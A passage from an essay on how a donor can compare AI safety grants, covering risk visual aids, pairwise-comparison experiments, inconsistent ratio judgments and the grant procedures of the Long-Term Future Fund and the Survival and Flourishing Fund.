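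However, the side-by-side result is weaker than it looks. One of the two programmes was always the version with the highest impact. Officials could easily see that the other was worse, but they responded much less to whether it was 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse. The two programmes also differed in only one feature, whereas a treaty study and a student workshop differ in almost everything. So I expect the donor to rank her grants correctly more often by comparing them, but not to get a good sense of how much better one is than another.

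She needs something like the calculator for that. If the treaty work costs $100,000 and averts 1,000 microdooms, and the workshops cost $10,000 and avert 10, then the treaty work costs $100 per microdoom averted and the workshops cost $1,000. The treaty work is therefore the better buy, regardless of how it feels.

She would have to do the sum every time, because officials who had already used either aid were no more sensitive when they went back to judging a programme alone.

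### Twenty-five thousand dots

Two small probabilities can look alike even side by side. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether pictures help people tell them apart. Their preliminary results, in the EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children’s Health Issues* (1999), come from telephone interviews with 1,104 Americans about a side-impact airbag.

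The airbag would cut the yearly risk of dying in a car crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000 for some people, and from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000 for others. The first cut is twice as large, so the first group should have offered to pay about twice as much. Before the interview, the researchers mailed most participants one of three visual aids: a linear risk ladder, a logarithmic risk ladder, or a large sheet with 25,000 dots. Both ladders were marked with familiar dangers, such as a fatal lightning strike.

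| Visual aid | Payment for the larger cut ÷ payment for the smaller | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.7–1.6 |
| Linear ladder | 1.37 | 0.9–2.0 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 1.65 | 1.1–2.4 |
| Dots | 1.92 | 1.3–2.9 |

The published paper likewise found that payments were consistent with proportionality for the dots and the logarithmic ladder, but not for the linear ladder. The intervals overlap too much to show that dots are better than the logarithmic ladder, and a twofold difference is a much easier test than the donor's hundredfold difference. The result is still encouraging because each person saw only one risk reduction and had nothing to compare it with. Although people misread logarithmic charts of Covid-19 cases, the logarithmic ladder did well, perhaps because its rungs came with explanations. One rung, for example, described a risk of 1 in 10,000 as equivalent to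 one death in a small town.

Verbal comparisons alone were less effective. In an earlier study, Hammitt and Graham compared small risks to minutes in a year, so that 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes, but this didn't make people in separate groups more sensitive to the size of a risk reduction.

The donor could draw 100,000 dots across four of the researchers' sheets, then circle 100 for the treaty work and one for the workshops. I would leave out the 95% baseline, because if she blackened 95,000 dots first, both grants would again look negligible.

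### When six researchers compared fifteen works

Dots and calculators only display existing estimates. When there are none, people can try comparing options directly. Moss (2022) argues in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that asking how much better A is than B is more concrete than asking for the value of A.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six effective altruism researchers compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. An app showed them two pieces at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher took an hour or two.

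The researchers mostly agreed on how to rank the work but differed widely on how far apart the items were in value. One judged the best work to be about a hundred thousand times as valuable as the worst, and another about four trillion times.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. One said that work M was twice as valuable as L, L a hundred times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. That makes M 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Another researcher had taken particular care to be consistent, yet two ways of calculating the ratio between the same pair of works from his comparisons gave 10 and 50,000.

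One participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition for what a piece of research had achieved unless he had thought about it deeply, since most of its value may depend on whether one particular funder read it. Comparing two such pieces side by side doesn't show whether that funder read either of them. Another participant suggested discussing the largest disagreements and then rating again. A reader warned that sharing opinions can make funders too cautious, because people may give more weight to each other's criticism than to each other's praise.

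Later that year, Sempere had six researchers compare nine large grants for *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. He thinks the method may be good for quick evaluations and finding disagreements. For important decisions, he recommends modelling how each grant would produce its benefits.

### A triangle that doesn't close

Suppose the donor sets her earlier figures aside and compares three grants of equal cost. The third would fund work on rules about when an AI company must delay a release. She judges the treaty work 4 times as good as the release rules, the release rules 10 times as good as the workshops, and the treaty work 5 times as good as the workshops.

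If she wrote down only the order, she would notice nothing wrong, because all three answers are consistent with ranking the treaty work first, the release rules second and the workshops third. But her first two answers imply that the treaty work is 40 times as good as the workshops, and her third answer was only 5 times. Her last two answers imply that the release rules are twice as good as the treaty work, which contradicts her first answer.

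A commenter on Sempere's first experiment proposed resolving this by placing every option on a logarithmic scale so as to minimize the squared differences between the stated and fitted gaps. For three options compared in pairs, this spreads the discrepancy equally among the three ratios. Here the discrepancy is 40/5 = 8, and its cube root is 2, so she halves the first two ratios and doubles the third.

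| Comparison | First answers | Error spread evenly | Error traced to its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty work ÷ release rules | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Release rules ÷ workshops | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Treaty work ÷ workshops | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Sempere's method instead takes the geometric mean of the routes from each option to a reference option. With the workshops as the reference, the treaty work scores √(40 × 5), or about 14, and the release rules score 10. The treaty work scores higher with either method, but its lead is smaller with this one.

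But the donor should look for the reason her comparisons disagree before she averages them. Perhaps she considered that a treaty might provoke a rival country when she compared the treaty work with the workshops, but forgot this when she compared the treaty work with the release rules. Once she accounts for that risk in both comparisons, she might decide that the treaty work is only half as good as the release rules. The three comparisons then agree exactly, as in the last column, and the release rules come first, whereas averaging would have led her to fund the wrong grant.

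With three grants, she can check every pair. Eighteen proposals make 153 pairs, so with a longer list she might compare only the top few.

### What funders do in practice

Most donors would rather read someone else's ranking than make their own. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much a donation to each AI safety charity would reduce the risk. Replies cited a few rough models, but none with GiveWell's rigour. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said the field changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date, and someone at Manifund said publishing criticism in a close-knit field takes thick skin. A follow-up in April 2026 turned up one new analysis, from Manifund, which covered only people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

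Large funders have their own procedures. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. That threshold had usually been between 2.0 and 2.5 but was 2.9 in 2023, and it may have changed since.

Scoring grants one at a time in this way has the weakness that Hsee's work would predict. A manager who knows the threshold can tell good grants from bad ones, but may not distinguish well among the good ones. The scale also can't show that one grant is a hundred times better than another, unless managers treat each extra point as multiplying a grant's value.

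The Long-Term Future Fund has partly made up for this in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which lists fictionalised versions of projects the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. The fund says extra donations would pay for projects of about this quality or slightly lower. The donor can therefore compare the treaty work with the stipend, which is roughly what the fund would buy with her money, rather than with the fund's best grants.

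The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a more elaborate method. The fund appoints recommenders (Nate Soares was one in 2025), and each states how much good each additional dollar would do for every applicant. A computer then simulates what would happen if the funder delegated different sums to different recommenders.

Stating marginal values avoids a mistake that is easy to make with a plain ranking. Suppose the first dollar to project A is worth 10 units, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. The first dollar to project B is worth 6 units, and the value falls steadily to zero at $1.2 million. A recommender with $700,000 who funds the top-ranked project until it can use no more will give A $500,000 and B $200,000, which yields 3.6 million units. But once A has $200,000, its next dollar is worth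 no more than B's first. The best split is $300,000 for A and $400,000 for B, where the next dollar to either project is worth 4 units. This split yields 4.1 million units.

In at least one earlier round, an applicant needed only one keen recommender rather than a majority. This protects unusual projects, but it also favours those that somebody has overrated, which is the optimizer's curse again. The fund has kept the S-Process for 2026. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, six recommenders will review applications in the main track, through which the fund expects to give out $10–20 million. There are also separate tracks for freedom and fairness, and new themed rounds.

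### The best of a bad list

In the donor's corrected triangle, the release rules, the treaty work and the workshops are worth 10, 5 and 1, but these values are only relative. If the workshops do almost nothing, ten times as much may also be almost nothing, so her ranking could be consistent even if none of the three grants is worth making.

The best grant on a list may do harm, and ratios don't show this well. "Ten times as good" makes no sense if the workshops raise the risk. Sempere ran into this problem when he started letting people give ranges instead of single numbers. Some of the averages weren't positive, so he couldn't take their geometric mean.

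Comparing options also doesn't reliably show what they are worth in money. Magat, Viscusi and Huber, in *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, asked consumers about safer chemical products in two ways. In all four applications, paired comparisons led to higher values for avoiding illness than direct questions about payment did. People can't have two true values for the same product, so at least one method gives the wrong amount.

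A simple precaution is to allow the answer "neither". *What policymakers want*, a 2026 study, shows participants two programmes and asks which, if any, they would recommend. The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold and negative scores serve the same purpose.

The donor can also add an option whose value she knows fairly well. If each of her grants costs $50,000, the same money could save about ten lives, at $5,000 each, through GiveWell's best charities. The release rules match that if they lower the risk of extinction by one in 800 million, after she subtracts any harm they might do. She can't find out whether they do by comparing them with the treaty work or the workshops.
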